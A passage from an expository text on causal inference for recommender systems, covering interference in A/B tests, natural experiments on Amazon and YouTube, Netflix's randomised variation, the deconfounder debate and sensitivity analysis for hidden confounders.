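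Suppose a film service tests an algorithm that shows more newly added films. Under the old algorithm, 20% of visits end with a finished film. The new one raises this by 1 percentage point directly, because people like seeing new films. Their responses also give the model data on which new films are good, and this helps everyone who gets recommendations from it. The extra gain is 4 points if all users supply such data and 2 points if half of them do.

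A full launch would give 20 + 1 + 4 = 25%, an improvement of 5 points. But in a test with half the users in each arm and a shared log, the new algorithm gets 20 + 1 + 2 = 23% and the old one gets 20 + 2 = 22%. The measured effect is 1 point, which leaves out four fifths of the benefit of a full launch.

The test can even rank the worse algorithm higher. Suppose people slightly dislike seeing untried films, so the direct effect is −1 point. A full launch would still raise the rate from 20% to 23%. But the test would show 21% for the new algorithm and 22% for the old one, so the service would probably reject the change.

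Shared data can distort a test even if neither algorithm is designed to explore. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) describes a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of its predictions of whether the user will finish the video and how long they will watch. A new algorithm that gives more weight to watching time will show more long videos. The pooled log then has more long videos than the old algorithm would have produced alone, and fewer than the new one would have. Models trained on this log may therefore make different predictions in both arms than they would if trained only on data from that arm's algorithm. This problem is separate from the confounding that occurs when a model trained on a shared log leaves out a feature that the other arm's policy used.

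### Evidence from a test on whole countries

Brennan and colleagues call the distortion from shared training data "symbiosis bias", and they looked for it in a test on a large commercial recommender. The test randomly assigned 25% of countries to an algorithm that boosted recently published content. Other countries kept the old algorithm, but its model trained on data from all countries.

Brennan and colleagues found that viewing of recent content rose more in control countries whose users watched more of the same content as users in treated countries. We would expect this if data from the treated countries affected the control countries. Among treated countries, overlap in viewing with other treated countries made almost no difference.

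The pattern fits the explanation well, but how much the countries overlapped was not random. Countries with similar tastes may also share a language, so a hit could spread between them even if the training data had no effect. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not fully rigorous evidence.

### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

An operator who only has to choose between two algorithms can tolerate an error in the estimated size of the effect if the sign is right. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025), whether the estimate has the right sign depends on why the worse algorithm is worse.

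Suppose a service has two films, and viewers finish one of them 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. A greedy algorithm shows each film once, then always shows the one with the higher average completion rate so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the first viewer of the better film doesn't finish it and the first viewer of the worse film does. The better film's average is then zero, and the worse film's average can never fall to zero, so the algorithm never shows the better film again. An algorithm that sometimes tries both films avoids this, but viewers are less likely to finish when it shows them the worse one.

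If the two algorithms share a log, the greedy one can learn from the other's experiments without exploring itself. Li and colleagues measure each algorithm's loss compared with always showing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of visits. When it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm, its loss stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. The test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would eventually do worse if launched to everyone.

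Sharing data gives no such help to an algorithm that explores too much, which keeps running unnecessary experiments during the test, so its results stay worse. For two common families of exploring algorithms, Li and colleagues prove that the comparison still has the correct sign when the algorithms share data.

Operators rarely know in advance whether an algorithm explores too much or too little, so Li and colleagues suggest a warning sign. Companies often increase a new algorithm's share of traffic in stages. If the average over all users falls when the algorithm that looks better gets more traffic, that algorithm may be relying on the other one's data. In the film example with a direct effect of −1 point, the old algorithm looks better, but raising its share from 50% to 90% would lower the overall rate from 21.5% to 20.3%.

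The warning compares different periods, so a holiday or a popular new release could trigger or prevent it. The proofs also assume that one option is best for everyone and that its quality never changes, a far simpler setting than a real catalogue.

### When the new algorithm gets little traffic

A new algorithm can also look worse in a test because the rest of the service has not adapted to it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, define this bias in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* as the measured effect minus the effect of a full launch. It includes the effects of shared training data and of everything that changes only when most users have the new system. For example, creators may not adjust their work to suit a ranking rule that applies to few users, and a multiplayer game that the new algorithm recommends may not attract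 enough players to be fun.

The bias has two parts because each arm performs differently in the test than it would alone. Suppose that, in the original version of the example, the film service gives the new algorithm only 10% of users. The new algorithm gets 21.4%, which is 3.6 points below its full-launch rate, and the old one gets 20.4%, which is 0.4 points above the rate it would get alone. The measured effect is therefore 4 points too small. When the new algorithm has little traffic, most of the error comes from its arm.

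Zheng and Zhao describe a redesign of the thumbnails in a recommendation feed, launched in two phases. The test before each launch found no significant effect, but later analysis found an improvement. Changes to ranking algorithms also showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators improved their thumbnails to fit the new format, and that content favoured by the new design gained momentum as more people saw it.

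They give no figures for these cases. Results after a full launch are hard to interpret because no users remain on the old system for comparison. *COTTI* (2026) reports a ten-day A/B test in which a new recommendation model raised the conversion rate by 3.14%, followed by a launch to all traffic. It treats the post-launch results as purely descriptive because there was no concurrent control group.

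Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with equal traffic and checking whether the measured effect grows as the new algorithm reaches more users. This check would miss the problem in the film example, because the gap between the arms is 1 point at any traffic level. The overall average would rise from 20.5% to 22.5% as the new algorithm's share of traffic went from 10% to 50%, so both the average and the gap are worth tracking.

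### The sleep campaign as an experiment

The sleep-reminder campaign also reached only a small share of users. The Chinese platform that ran it, which has over 400 million daily users, assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group over the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. In the week before the campaign, the groups were very similar in demographics and usage.

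The treatment changed at most one recommendation per user, out of the roughly 400 that a typical user gets each day, because the boost switched off once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

The increases of 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in overall use are averages over the whole treatment group. If the campaign affected only people who received a reminder, then among users who saw one because of the boost, late-night use rose by about 93% and overall use by about 14%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the effects look unusually large for such a small change. As a check, they looked at live streams, which the boost did not affect, and found no difference between the groups. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher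 in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues warn that interference could have affected these figures. The recommender trains on data from all users, so treated users' responses may have changed what the control group saw. Videos that became popular in the treatment group could also have risen in everyone's rankings. Both effects would have raised use in the control group and narrowed the gap between the groups, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the interference to be limited because few users were in the treatment group and each person's feed depends mainly on their own history.

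Anything the recommender learned about celebrity videos in general would have reached both groups, so comparing them would not detect it. The lasting gap between the groups must come mainly from what the system learned about individual treated users, or from those users' new habits. A campaign aimed at everyone could therefore have had a larger effect than the one measured.

### Keeping the arms apart

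Operators can reduce interference in several ways. In cluster randomisation, the operator assigns whole groups of similar users, such as countries, to one algorithm. In data diversion, the operator assigns individual users but trains each algorithm only on its own users' responses. Two-sided designs divide the items as well, so each arm has its own users and its own part of the catalogue.

The film example shows how the first two designs compare. In the cluster design, suppose a user's own cluster provides three quarters of what the model learns about new films for that user. The rest comes from other clusters, half of which have the new algorithm.

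| | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | 23% | 22% | 1 point |
| Separate training data | 23% | 20% | 3 points |
| Clusters | 24.5% | 20.5% | 4 points |
| Full launch | 25% | 20% | 5 points |

Training each algorithm only on its own users' data stops the old algorithm from benefiting from data the new one generates, but it leaves the new algorithm with only half the data it would have after a full launch. Randomising clusters of similar users reduces this problem because most of the useful data come from similar users. Randomly formed clusters would do no better than the ordinary test.

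Brennan and colleagues compared all three designs in a simulation with 100 users and a catalogue that grew to 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated by almost a factor of ten how often an algorithm's users chose an item. All three designs reduced the error in the measured effect, and in the main results the two-sided design reduced it most and the cluster design least. The cluster design did not add a new bias from smaller training sets or catalogues, but its estimates were less precise because assigning whole groups leaves fewer independent units to compare.

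### The cost of separate training data

Training each model on less data can make both of them worse, and not always equally, especially if one arm is much smaller than the other. An operator can avoid unequal arms by comparing only two small groups of the same size, but then both models have little data. Li and colleagues add that large companies run many tests at once, and training and storing separate neural networks for each test would be expensive.

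Si's alternative trains both models on the shared log but weights its rows differently for each, much as policies are evaluated from logs by reweighting. A classifier estimates the probability that each user-item pair came from the new algorithm's arm. If the arms are the same size and that probability is 80%, the row gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when training the new model and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when training the old one. With accurate weights, each model trains on the mix of data that its own algorithm would have produced. Si tested this only in simulations.

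Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, take a simpler approach at the Korean advertising company Dable. Their system bids in auctions for ad space and records a user's response only if it wins. A new model trained on data from the old model's auctions may therefore train on ads it would not have chosen, in auctions it would not have won. Their filter reruns each of these auctions through the new model and drops it from the training data if the new model's choice of ad or price differs too much from the old model's.

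For example, suppose the old model chose an ad that the new model ranks fourth out of 30, and bid $2.00 where the new model would have bid $1.50. Three of the 30 ads rank higher, so the disagreement about the ad is 3/30 = 10%, and the disagreement about the price is 0.50/2.00 = 25%. If the tolerance for each is 20%, the price disagreement is too large, so the new model would not train on this row.

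In simulations and on the live system, results with filtered logs were closer to those of a model free of interference than results with full sharing or full separation. But the best tolerances varied between settings, so each company would have to run further tests to find its own.

### The cost of splitting the catalogue

Two-sided designs are useful when items compete for attention. If a platform promotes half of its new creators, the promoted videos take views from the other half, and comparing the two groups counts those lost views as part of the benefit. Giving each group its own viewers prevents this, but those viewers then have fewer videos to choose from.

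Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured this loss at Snap, which runs Snapchat. They used an A/A test, in which every group gets the same algorithm, so any difference must come from the design. One group of viewers could see new and little-known posts from 70% of creators, and another group of the same size could see them from 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time viewing these posts and completed 19.0% fewer stories. In a smaller test group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time was 29.8% lower.

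The losses across the whole feed were about a tenth as large, because established content was not restricted. But companies often use two-sided tests to study new content and new creators, where the losses were largest.

A large platform might seem to have plenty of good videos left even in a tenth of its catalogue. Shen and colleagues argue that this depends on how common exceptionally good matches are. A recommender picks the best match it can find, so removing videos hurts most when the best few are far better than the rest. In the worst case they consider, keeping a share p of the catalogue lowers the quality of the best match by

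L = 1 − p^(1/α),

where a smaller α means that the best matches stand out more. The size of the catalogue does not appear in the formula, so growth would not reduce the loss. If quality has an upper limit, the loss shrinks towards zero as the catalogue grows.

The experiment cannot show which case applies. For viewing time, Shen and colleagues estimate α at 14.9, which gives a 12% loss when the catalogue shrinks to a seventh of its size. The same value predicts a 21.3% loss for the smallest cell, but they observed 29.8%, so the formula underestimates the loss for very small shares.

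These figures make two-sided tests hard to run on a platform. To keep the loss in viewing time below 5%, each arm would need 47% of all viewers and creators. To meet the same limit for completed stories, each arm would need more than half of all viewers and creators, which is impossible with two arms. In a real A/B test, both arms lose quality, so most of the loss cancels out when the operator compares them. But the measured effect applies to a service with worse matches than users would get after a launch.

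### Choosing a design

Another option is a switchback test, which gives everyone the same algorithm at any one time but alternates between the old and new ones. This avoids splitting the catalogue. However, Li and colleagues point out that a customer may buy an item after the switch because the previous algorithm recommended it, and that demand changes with the seasons. A model that keeps training will also carry what it learned in one period into the next.

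*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) suggests choosing a design by its worst-case score across plausible kinds of interference. The score combines bias, precision, cost and other concerns. In the paper's examples, ordinary user randomisation scored best for an advertising dataset, a switchback for a fashion-recommendation dataset, and cluster randomisation for the video dataset KuaiRand. Shekhar and Howard added simulated interference to the data and chose the score's weights themselves, so the results illustrate the method but don't show which design a real service should use.

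### Experiments from outside the platform

Researchers who cannot change a recommender can still experiment on it with automated accounts. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) uses such accounts to test whether YouTube's recommendations lead people to more partisan videos than they would otherwise choose. The study took real viewing histories, recorded between October 2021 and December 2022, from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users.

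For each chosen user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that user's history, so that they started with the same watch history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched. The other three followed recommendations instead: one picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar, and one picked a random video from the homepage. Because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical histories, the researchers repeated the experiment two or three times for most users.

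Of the 125 chosen users, 93 had mostly far-right news histories, although such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bots that copied real people. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate news. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before switching. These recommendations lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the longer history.

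The bots provide good evidence about how YouTube responds to a given history, and they show that blindly following its recommendations did not, on average, make these users' viewing more partisan. They provide weaker evidence about what people would do without recommendations. In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, an Annenberg School for Communication article about the study, Hosseinmardi says that users "may have viewed the same content, or worse, even without any recommendations". The experiment did not test this, because the people whose histories the bots copied had been using YouTube with its recommendations, so some of what the study counts as their own preference may come from earlier recommendations.

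Real people also choose among recommendations. Someone who always picks the most partisan video in the sidebar could end up with a very different history from a bot that picks at random. The bots have no opinions to change and never get bored or close the app. They are also a negligible share of YouTube's audience, so the experiment cannot show how its models would change if millions of people behaved like the bots.

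## Natural experiments in browsing logs

Researchers with no control over a platform can still study real people, not only bots, if an accident changed what those people saw for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. This is called a natural experiment because the accident takes the place of random assignment.

Many accidents are poor substitutes for an experiment. In February 2026, a fault in YouTube's recommendation system stopped videos from appearing on the homepage and in the app, according to RNZ's *Major outage on YouTube website* (2026). TechRadar's *YouTube was down* (2026) reports that the problems lasted about 90 minutes. Comparing viewing before and during the fault would not isolate how much viewing the recommendations cause, because the fault also emptied the homepage, which people use to get around the site.

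### Instrumental variables

Suppose X affects Y, and unrecorded factors U affect both. A third variable, Z, is an instrumental variable (or instrument) for X if it meets three conditions:

- Z affects X.
- Z is independent of U.
- Z affects Y only through X.

The graph is

Z → X → Y, with X ← U → Y.

The second condition means that nothing in the graph links Z with U, and the third means that no arrow runs directly from Z to Y. Researchers can confirm the first condition from data but not the other two, because nobody has recorded U. The YouTube fault breaks the third condition, because it could reduce viewing by emptying the homepage as well as by removing recommendations.

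If Z is either 0 or 1, the Wald estimator of the effect is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]).

The instrumental-variable estimate divides the change in the average outcome Y by the change in the average cause X when the instrument Z changes. Suppose Y = ρX + U, where U is independent of Z. When Z changes, the average of U stays the same, so the average of Y changes by ρ times the change in the average of X. The ratio therefore equals ρ.

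Because X and Y have a hidden common cause, this result requires assuming a linear equation in addition to the graph. If the effect differs between people, the ratio can still be interpreted as the average effect among those whose X the instrument changed, provided that the instrument never raises X for some people and lowers it for others. This average is called the local average treatment effect. The estimate for people who saw a sleep reminder because of the boost came from the same kind of division.

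Companies can also use their A/B tests as instruments. Athey and colleagues describe earlier work that used the assignment of users to ranking algorithms as an instrument to estimate the effect of an item's position on the page. Random assignment guarantees the second condition but not the third, since a new algorithm may also change the items around the one being studied. *Enough?* (2025), which questions treating recommenders as natural experiments, adds that an instrument may identify only a local effect rather than the effect of interest.

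### A surge of visitors to one product

Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. If we simply count clicks, we credit the recommender with that visit, but the same person might have searched for a hat anyway. This is the same question we asked about the camera buyer, but about clicks and averaged over many people. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) answered it in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, using records that people outside Amazon could collect.

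The records came from 2.1 million users of the Bing Toolbar, a browser add-on, who had agreed to share their browsing history. The records covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products from September 2013 to May 2014. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for the type of link a visitor had followed, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, which came through search or ordinary browsing.

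They looked for days when one product had a sudden surge of visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed steady. The surge is the instrument, visits to the first product are the cause, and clicks on the recommendations are the outcome. Here is an invented example, in which a television programme mentions a novel and the novel's page recommends a cookbook:

| | Ordinary day | Day of the surge | Change |
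|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the novel's page | 1,000 | 6,000 | +5,000 |
| Direct visits to the cookbook's page | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Clicks from the novel to the cookbook | 120 | 270 | +150 |

The usual click rate is 12%, but the extra visitors click only 150/5,000 = 3% of the time. To explain the difference, Sharma and colleagues divide clicks into two kinds. Causal clicks come from people who would not otherwise have viewed the recommended product, and convenience clicks come from people who would have found it anyway. In their notation, the number of clicks is

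r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′,

where v is the number of visits to the first product, v′ is the number of those visits that could have led to the recommended product without the recommendation, and σ is the share that would have done so. If direct visits to the cookbook stay steady, interest in it has probably stayed steady too, so v′ is the same on both days. The convenience clicks then cancel out of the change, which leaves ρ = 150/5,000 = 3%.

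On an ordinary day, a 3% causal rate gives at most 30 causal clicks from 1,000 visits. At least 90 of the 120 clicks, or 75%, would have happened anyway. The 30 is a maximum because the calculation applies the 3% rate to every visitor, including those who already wanted the cookbook.

The real surges were much smaller. A day counted as a surge if a product's visits were at least five times its median, its previous day's figure and its average for the previous week. This gave 4,774 surges on 4,126 products, most with fewer than 100 recorded visits and the largest with 628. Many led to no clicks on recommendations, so the researchers had to combine the surges. After dropping those in which interest in the recommended products also seemed to change, they estimated a causal click rate of about 3%. They concluded that at least 75% of the clicks on these recommendations would probably have happened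 anyway.

### What could go wrong with the surges

An event that raises interest in one product can also raise interest in the product recommended with it. When George Saunders appeared on *The Colbert Report* to promote a new book, Amazon's page for it recommended his earlier ones. Viewers might have looked for those earlier books without any recommendation, so the study checks direct visits to the recommended products.

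However, the check was fairly loose, because it allowed direct visits to a recommended product to vary by up to 30% of the size of the surge. In the invented example that would be 1,500 visits, ten times the number of extra clicks. If interest in both products did rise together, some of the extra clicks were convenience clicks and the true causal rate is below 3%, which would strengthen the conclusion. The estimate was about 4% with the loosest check and fell as the check became stricter. But stricter checks also favoured recommendations that attracted little interest, which would lower the click rate for a different reason.

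The conclusion could be weaker if surge visitors differ from ordinary ones. People who follow a link to one advertised book may leave as soon as they have seen it, while people who are already browsing may be more curious about other products. Suppose 6% of ordinary visitors would view the cookbook only if it were recommended. Then the recommendation would cause up to 60 of the 120 usual clicks, and as few as half might have happened anyway.

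Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference. Deal websites supplied about 3% of visits to e-books during surges, and excluding those visits changed the results little. Leaving out the holiday season didn't change them significantly either. A manual check of 30 products found no noticeable price changes on the day of the surge. But surge visitors were more likely than usual to have a strong interest in the product's category. None of these checks measures how willing people are to browse, so the 75% is a lower limit only if surge visitors respond to recommendations much as ordinary visitors do.

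The products were also more popular than average for Amazon's catalogue, and e-books were overrepresented. The study covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which were not personalized. It estimated the effect of one product's recommendations at a time. If Amazon removed all its recommendations, people would probably search more, so Sharma and colleagues expect the effect of the whole system to be smaller than their estimate suggests.

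Recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30% of page visits in the data. If the recommender caused 25% of these visits, it caused about 8% of all visits. An earlier randomised experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site found that recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The similarity is encouraging, but the experiment used a different site and the 25% was estimated from only one kind of recommendation.

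A more recent experiment also found recommendations that seemed to make no difference. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) describes a policy that tries to leave out recommendations for content people would play anyway. In an A/B test on Spotify's home page, the policy showed 7% fewer recommendations, with no statistically significant change in how much people listened to the recommended content.

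### The split-door criterion

Waiting for surges wastes most of the data. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016), in *Split-door criterion*, use any period in which visits to one product vary independently of direct visits to another. The name comes from splitting the outcome into two parts. For a recommended product, Y_R is the number of visits through the recommendation and Y_D is the number of direct visits. X is the number of visits to the page that shows the recommendation, and U is unrecorded demand for the recommended product. The graph has the arrows

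X → Y_R, U → X, U → Y_R and U → Y_D.

If demand affects both X and Y_D, they should be correlated. In a linear version of the model,

Cov(X, Y_D) = γ₁γ₃ Var(U),

where γ₁ is the effect of U on X and γ₃ is its effect on Y_D. If the covariance is zero and γ₃ is not, then either demand has no effect on X or demand is constant. In both cases the back-door path from X to Y_R is closed, and P(y_R | do(x)) = P(y_R | x). Unlike the conditions for an instrument, the independence of X and Y_D involves only recorded variables, so an analyst can test it.

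The method still requires two untestable assumptions. The first is that independence in the data does not come from effects that happen to cancel out. The second, called connectedness, is that anything that affects both X and Y_R also affects Y_D. Sharma and colleagues consider this plausible on Amazon because people who want a product can easily search for it. Connectedness could fail if people with spare time open more product pages and click on more recommendations but are no more likely to look for the recommended product directly.

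The researchers applied the criterion to the same browsing data, divided into 15-day periods. For each pair of products, they compared the observed relationship between X and Y_D with those they got after replacing X with random draws from the data. They kept a pair only if its p-value was above 0.95, meaning that at least 95% of the random versions showed a relationship at least as strong. The usual test looks for small p-values instead. The 0.95 threshold is strict, since a truly independent pair would pass only about one time in twenty. Lowering it to 0.80 gave almost three times as many cases, but about one in five of them was probably invalid.

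With the strict threshold, more than 7,000 of about 114,000 cases passed. The causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with 9.6% from a simple count over all pairs, so nearly 75% of the clicks would probably have happened anyway. The cases covered nearly a quarter of the products studied, with a mix of categories close to that of the full set. This partly addresses the objection that products with surges are unusual.

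Both studies used the same users and the same nine months, so the agreement with the earlier estimate is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data. The criterion can also miss convenience clicks that arrive at a steady rate. In the invented example, suppose the same number of people who already want the cookbook visit the novel's page every day. Direct visits to the cookbook then need not rise and fall with visits to the novel, so the pair can pass the test. The method would count these people's clicks as causal because it divides all the clicks by all the visits. The surge method uses only the change, which subtracts them.

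### Netflix's own randomness

Netflix's recommender varies some of its choices at random to learn. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used this variation to estimate how recommendations affected about two million American users over 35 days. They assume that what the recommender showed was unrelated to what people wanted, after accounting for the information it used. Their model describes each user only through past viewing, so the assumption could fail if the recommender also used something else, such as the time of day.

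Unlike the outside researchers who studied Amazon, the Netflix researchers could check their model with a separate randomised experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed each of eight groups of about a million users more titles from one category and fewer from others. The researchers measured where the viewing went when some titles became less prominent, including how much of it stopped. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

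The model predicts that engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would fall by 12% if the recommender were replaced with one that showed everyone the most popular titles, and by 4% if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation. The experiment supports these figures only indirectly, because its changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests and did not replace the whole system. The figures also assume that users' behaviour stays fixed, so they leave out people who would cancel their subscriptions after months of worse recommendations.

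The model also compares users who were shown a title with average users who were not. About 51% of the difference in their chances of watching it came from the first group's existing tastes, 42% from showing the title to people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and 7% from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

### A regulator changes Amazon's algorithm

A natural experiment can also capture some of the reactions that a fixed-behaviour estimate leaves out. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, an algorithm chooses which one becomes the Featured Offer. On 3 May 2024, after an investigation by the UK's competition regulator, Amazon stopped using eligibility for Prime delivery as a criterion in Britain. *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition* (Cai, Han and Gu, 2025) compares the 40 days before and after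 this change in Britain with the same days in the United States, where the algorithm stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two markets would have followed parallel trends without the change.

Clicks on products rose by 0.9% relative to the United States, and the prices of featured offers fell by 0.3%. But the share of featured offers with delivery within five days fell by 1.4 percentage points, and products' sales ranks worsened by 2.6%. Sellers who had ranked low cut their prices and tended to move from popular products to less popular ones. An estimate based on replaying old auctions or reweighting old logs would have missed these responses by sellers. However, 40 days is too short to show how the market settled.

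The results are harder to attribute to the algorithm alone. Amazon's commitments to the regulator also restricted its use of rival sellers' data and let sellers negotiate their own rates for Prime deliveries. Either change could affect prices and delivery without going through the algorithm. Only one country received the treatment, so anything else that happened in Britain that May could also have contributed.

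Cai and colleagues interpret the worse sales ranks as a fall in purchases, but a rank only compares a product with others in its category. If the popular products in their sample moved down, other products must have moved up, and total sales could have stayed the same.

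## Estimating effects when confounders are unmeasured

The Amazon and Netflix studies relied on changes in what people saw that were unrelated to what they wanted. A researcher with only a table of film ratings usually has no such change to use, and cannot list everything that led people to watch those films. Researchers can still try to estimate how people would respond to films they did not choose. They can infer the missing confounders from viewing patterns, limit how much bias the confounders could cause, add a small randomised sample, or train a neural network on simulated data.

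### Inferring confounders from what people watch

A taste for westerns affects whether someone watches hundreds of different films. Even if nobody records this taste, it leaves a pattern in the person's viewing. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, use such patterns to build a substitute for the unrecorded confounders. They start with a table of ratings and a table of exposures, in which a_ui is 1 if user u rated film i and 0 if not. The method has four steps:

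1. Fit a model of the exposures. It gives each user a list of non-negative numbers, π_u, and each film another list, λ_i, so that the inner product π_u · λ_i predicts whether the user rated the film.
2. Calculate the expected exposure, â_ui, for every user and film. This is the substitute confounder.
3. Fit a model of the ratings, y_ui(a) = (θ_u · β_i)a + γ_u â_ui + noise. The first term is ordinary matrix factorisation, and γ_u sets how strongly expected exposure affects this user's ratings.
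4. Set a to 1 for the films the user has not rated, and recommend those with the highest predicted ratings.

The paper gives the example of a user who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, which are hard to find where she lives. Suppose her expected exposure is 0.8 for a western and 0.05 for a Korean drama, her γ is 1, and she gave both four stars. The model then attributes 3.2 of the western's stars and 3.95 of the drama's to her taste. It will therefore recommend more Korean dramas than a method that counts her drama ratings as just two among many.

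The justification is that a trait affecting exposure to several films makes those exposures correlated. If the exposures become independent once the user's factors π_u are held fixed, π_u should account for every such trait. The proof assumes that no confounder affects exposure to only one film, that the number of films grows without limit, and that the exposures follow the model in step 1.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested the method on the Yahoo! song ratings and the coat ratings, both of which include ratings of randomly chosen items. These are the mean squared errors for users the model had already seen, so lower is better:

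| | Yahoo! songs | Coats |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 1.963 | 1.422 |
| With inverse propensity weights | 1.893 | 1.358 |
| With the substitute confounder | 1.768 | 1.341 |

They repeated the comparison with two other rating models, two other measures and new users. Adjusting for the substitute confounder improved the results in 34 of 36 comparisons.

Ratings of random items are a much better test than ordinary logs, but the improvement may not come from removing confounding. Which items a person chose to rate also indicates their taste, and ordinary matrix factorisation ignores this information. Weighted matrix factorisation already uses the unrated items. On the Yahoo! songs, the substitute confounder raised the ranking score from 0.772 to 0.819 for the ordinary version, but only from 0.820 to 0.823 for the weighted one. This fits the simpler explanation that the improvement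 comes from using information about which items people rated, although the weighted version's prediction error still fell by about a fifth.

Deep-Deconf, the extension by Zhu and colleagues, replaces the exposure model with a neural network that can represent more complicated patterns. Its rating model uses all the items a user saw together, since one recommendation may affect the response to another. Few users see the same set of items, so the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. Zhu and colleagues reduce this variation by adding features that help predict ratings, such as age and location.

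They also found that increasing the confounding first improved recommendations and then made them worse. Their explanation is that shared confounders carry useful information about what similar users like. If so, accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well a method has removed confounding.

### Disputes over the substitute confounder

The recommender applies the deconfounder, a general method that Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed in 2018. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) presents two counterexamples to the general claims behind such methods, showing that the same data can fit contradictory causal explanations even when there are many causes.

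In an invented example, a service has thousands of horror films, and the share of them that a user watches reveals exactly how much that user likes horror. Users who watch twice as many horror films as average are 10 points happier with the service. That difference could come entirely from the films, entirely from the users' taste, or partly from each. Adjusting for taste cannot separate these possibilities, because users with the same taste always watch the same share.

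Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, describe this as a failure of overlap. The method computes the substitute from the exposures, so holding the substitute fixed restricts how the exposures can vary. Using fewer films would not help, because the substitute would then be only a rough guess at the user's taste and would leave some confounding.

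The problem is less severe for a single recommendation. One film among thousands hardly changes the share, so two users with the same inferred taste can still differ in whether they watched it. Wang, Liang and colleagues defend their method this way, saying that it concerns the effect of one film on its own rating and that D'Amour's examples rest on different assumptions. This defence does not cover a policy that would replace most of what a user sees.

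*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) disputes the central claim that any variable that makes the causes independent is enough to control for all shared confounding. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (Wang and Blei, 2020) replies that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions. Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that two assumptions in this reply would be sufficient, but regarded them as new. The two sides still disagree about what the original paper proved, but neither now argues that making the causes independent is enough to justify the method.

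An earlier reply by Wang and Blei, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), lists conditions for using the deconfounder, two of which are hard to meet in a recommender. One is that no unobserved confounder affects only a single cause. For example, someone who loved a novel is more likely to watch the film based on it and to rate that film highly, but loving the novel may not affect which other films they watch or how they rate them. Zhu and colleagues rely on a large catalogue to rule out such confounders, but a larger catalogue also has more films with confounders of their own.

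The other condition is that the causes should not affect one another, as they do in a time series and usually do in a recommender. Someone who watches the first film in a series is more likely to be offered the second, so the two exposures are correlated even without a shared confounder. The exposure model may wrongly include this correlation in its estimate of the user's taste.

D'Amour's *Comment* (2019) does not accept the deconfounder as a way to get a single estimate, but presents its ideas as promising for sensitivity analysis, which gives a range of estimates instead.

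### Limiting the effect of hidden confounders

Sensitivity analysis leaves the confounders unknown and calculates how far they could shift the result. It needs a log, a set of estimated propensities and a number Γ that limits the strength of the hidden confounding. Li (2026), in *PUID*, describes a version that is common in research on recommenders. Let p be the estimated probability that a user rates an item, given the recorded features, and let p̃ be the true probability, which also depends on hidden factors. The assumption is that the odds differ by at most a factor of Γ:

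1/Γ ≤ [p̃/(1 − p̃)] / [p/(1 − p)] ≤ Γ.

It follows that the correct inverse propensity weight, 1/p̃, lies between

1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1)Γ.

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding and both limits equal 1/p.

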